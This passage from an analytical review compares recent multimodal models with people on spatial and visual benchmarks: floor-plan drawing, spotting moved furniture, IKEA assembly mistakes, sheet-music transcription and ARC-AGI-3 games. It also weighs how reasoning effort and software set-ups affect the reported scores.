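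Drawing a floor plan from 20 photographs is hard for people too, and they scored only 0.586. Most of the tests described earlier were fairly easy for people, who scored between 80% and 99%, yet models failed them. Gemini 4 Carbon's tie with people on the floor-plan task is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model can do what people do easily.

### Why Astra does better with apartments than with furniture

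After adjusting for chance, GPT-6 Astra's floor-plan score is about 85% of the human score. With the same adjustment, Astra Pro scores 0.20 on *Same Space or Not* and people score 0.78, so the model reaches about a quarter of the human level. The use of two different versions of Astra is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since the Pro version has the lower result.

Spotting moved objects requires more precise camera estimates than drawing a floor plan does. A small error in a camera's estimated direction can make a chair seem to have moved, but it rarely changes which room a door leads to. A model with a rough idea of the camera positions could therefore draw a good floor plan and still fail to spot a moved chair. This fits the finding that Astra Pro located far more of the moved objects once it had the true camera parameters.

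Knowing what rooms usually look like is also little help in identifying the altered picture in *Same Space or Not*, because a chair can stand almost anywhere in a room.

### Finding mistakes in assembled furniture

Models have quickly become better at comparing a real object with a drawing, according to a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best model of November 2025 identified the assembly mistake in a photograph of IKEA furniture 28% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so about 80% of the time in September 2026 (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up*, 2026).

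According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, an automatically generated news item and so a weaker source, the test uses 60 photographs of furniture that someone assembled wrongly on purpose, and the model has to check each one against the assembly instructions. If that number is right, the two scores correspond to about 17 and 48 correct answers. Each score has a margin of error of 10 or 11 percentage points, which is small compared with the improvement.

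This task resembles viewpoint change because assembly instructions usually show the furniture from a fixed angle and a photograph may show it from another, so the model has to match the parts across two views. Some of the mistakes also involve orientation, such as a bracket that faces the wrong way. Astra Pro was very poor at detecting changes in orientation in *Same Space or Not*.

The instructions may account for much of the difference because they show clearly how each part should sit, whereas a model comparing four views of a room has to work out the original arrangement. Astra Pro also found many more of the moved objects when Cao and colleagues replaced a misleading picture with a clear frontal view of the room.

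Neither news item gives a human score, so the furniture test is evidence of rapid progress but not of human-level performance. DoNews also puts the open model Kimi K3 about seven months behind the leading models on this test. This gap matters for the four explanations because the experiments on models' internal states used open models, mostly much smaller than Kimi K3, and their findings may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon.

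### Fine detail in flat pictures

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes 40 test results, but none is for MindCube, MMSI-Bench, VSI-Bench or ERQA, a Google benchmark about the kinds of scene a robot might face. Many research groups use these benchmarks, so results on them would have helped compare the new model with its predecessors. The GPT-5 scores given earlier for the first three can't stand in for Astra, because GPT-5 came out about a year before it.

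Three of the results in the announcement do involve precise positions or shapes:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Locating items in screenshots (ScreenSpot-Pro, no tools) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Transcribing printed music (OpenScore String Quartets; 1 is perfect) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% |

The music result is the most striking. A note's pitch depends on whether it sits on a staff line or in the space next to it, and these positions may be only a few pixels apart. Astra can evidently make out much finer detail than the model OpenAI had released about two months earlier.

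This makes it less likely that coarse image patches, which Deng and colleagues suggested as a cause of failure in models of the GPT-5 generation, are the main reason for Astra's remaining errors. Astra's trouble with moved furniture probably comes from judging depth or relating several views. Reading sheet music requires neither, because the page is flat and shown from only one side.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

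The newest models are still far from full marks on a broader test. Humanity's Sixth Sense, which Scale Labs runs in partnership with Elorian, covers intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos. These are the three highest scores:

| Model and reasoning setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 55.4 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 53.6 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 46.6 ± 3.8 |

The first two scores are too close to say which model is better. Even the best score is about 45 points below a perfect score, although all three models ran at high or maximum reasoning settings. The ranking lists only models, so it doesn't show how they compare with people.

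The scores suggest that the newest models still have trouble with some visual problems. These scores are weaker evidence about viewpoint change, because intuitive visual reasoning also involves many other skills, and one overall score doesn't show which questions the models got wrong.

### Quick answers, long reasoning and outside help

The newest models earned their best results with long reasoning, notes or other help:

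| Test | Best model here | How it worked | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming camera movements (CameraBench sample) | GPT-6 Astra | High reasoning effort | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Agent with a notepad | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Furniture mistakes | GPT-6 Astra | About 3 minutes (median) | 80% | not given |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Gemini 4 Argon | High reasoning effort | 55.4% | not given |
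| *Same Space or Not* | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Four pictures, no camera data | 39.7% | 83.3% |

None of these scores shows how well a model would do if it had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning can make a very large difference. In the maze study, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the mazes with reasoning but few without it. OpenAI's announcement gives each model's highest score at any level of effort, so it doesn't show performance without reasoning either. The ScreenSpot-Pro result excludes tools, but it concerns flat screenshots.

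The newest models may still make simple mistakes about depth when they reason only briefly, though the evidence is a single example. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched people at floor plans, but at low reasoning effort it was one of the models that wrongly said Dan's pink cube would not fit through a gap.

Three minutes of written reasoning is a fair way for a model to solve a spatial problem, but the time matters if the claim is that the model perceives a room as readily as a person does. It also matters in practice. According to gen-ai.news, Epoch AI considers the models too slow to guide someone live through assembling a shelf, even though DoNews describes Astra as the fastest model in the test.

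Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, where the player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in one software set-up and 99.9% in another, which cost about $19,000 to run. The second set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

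Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, writing the mechanics as logical rules and using its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. This is evidence against the strongest version of the third explanation, that VLMs have no internal record they can update, because Astra can build such a record for a game and use it to predict what its actions will do.

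But the games take place on flat grids of coloured cells, where the position of everything is visible. Like the mazes, they don't require a model to recover depth or work out where a camera stood. Given a photograph of a furnished room, a model has to do both before it has anything to record, and Astra Pro still did much worse than people on that part of the task.
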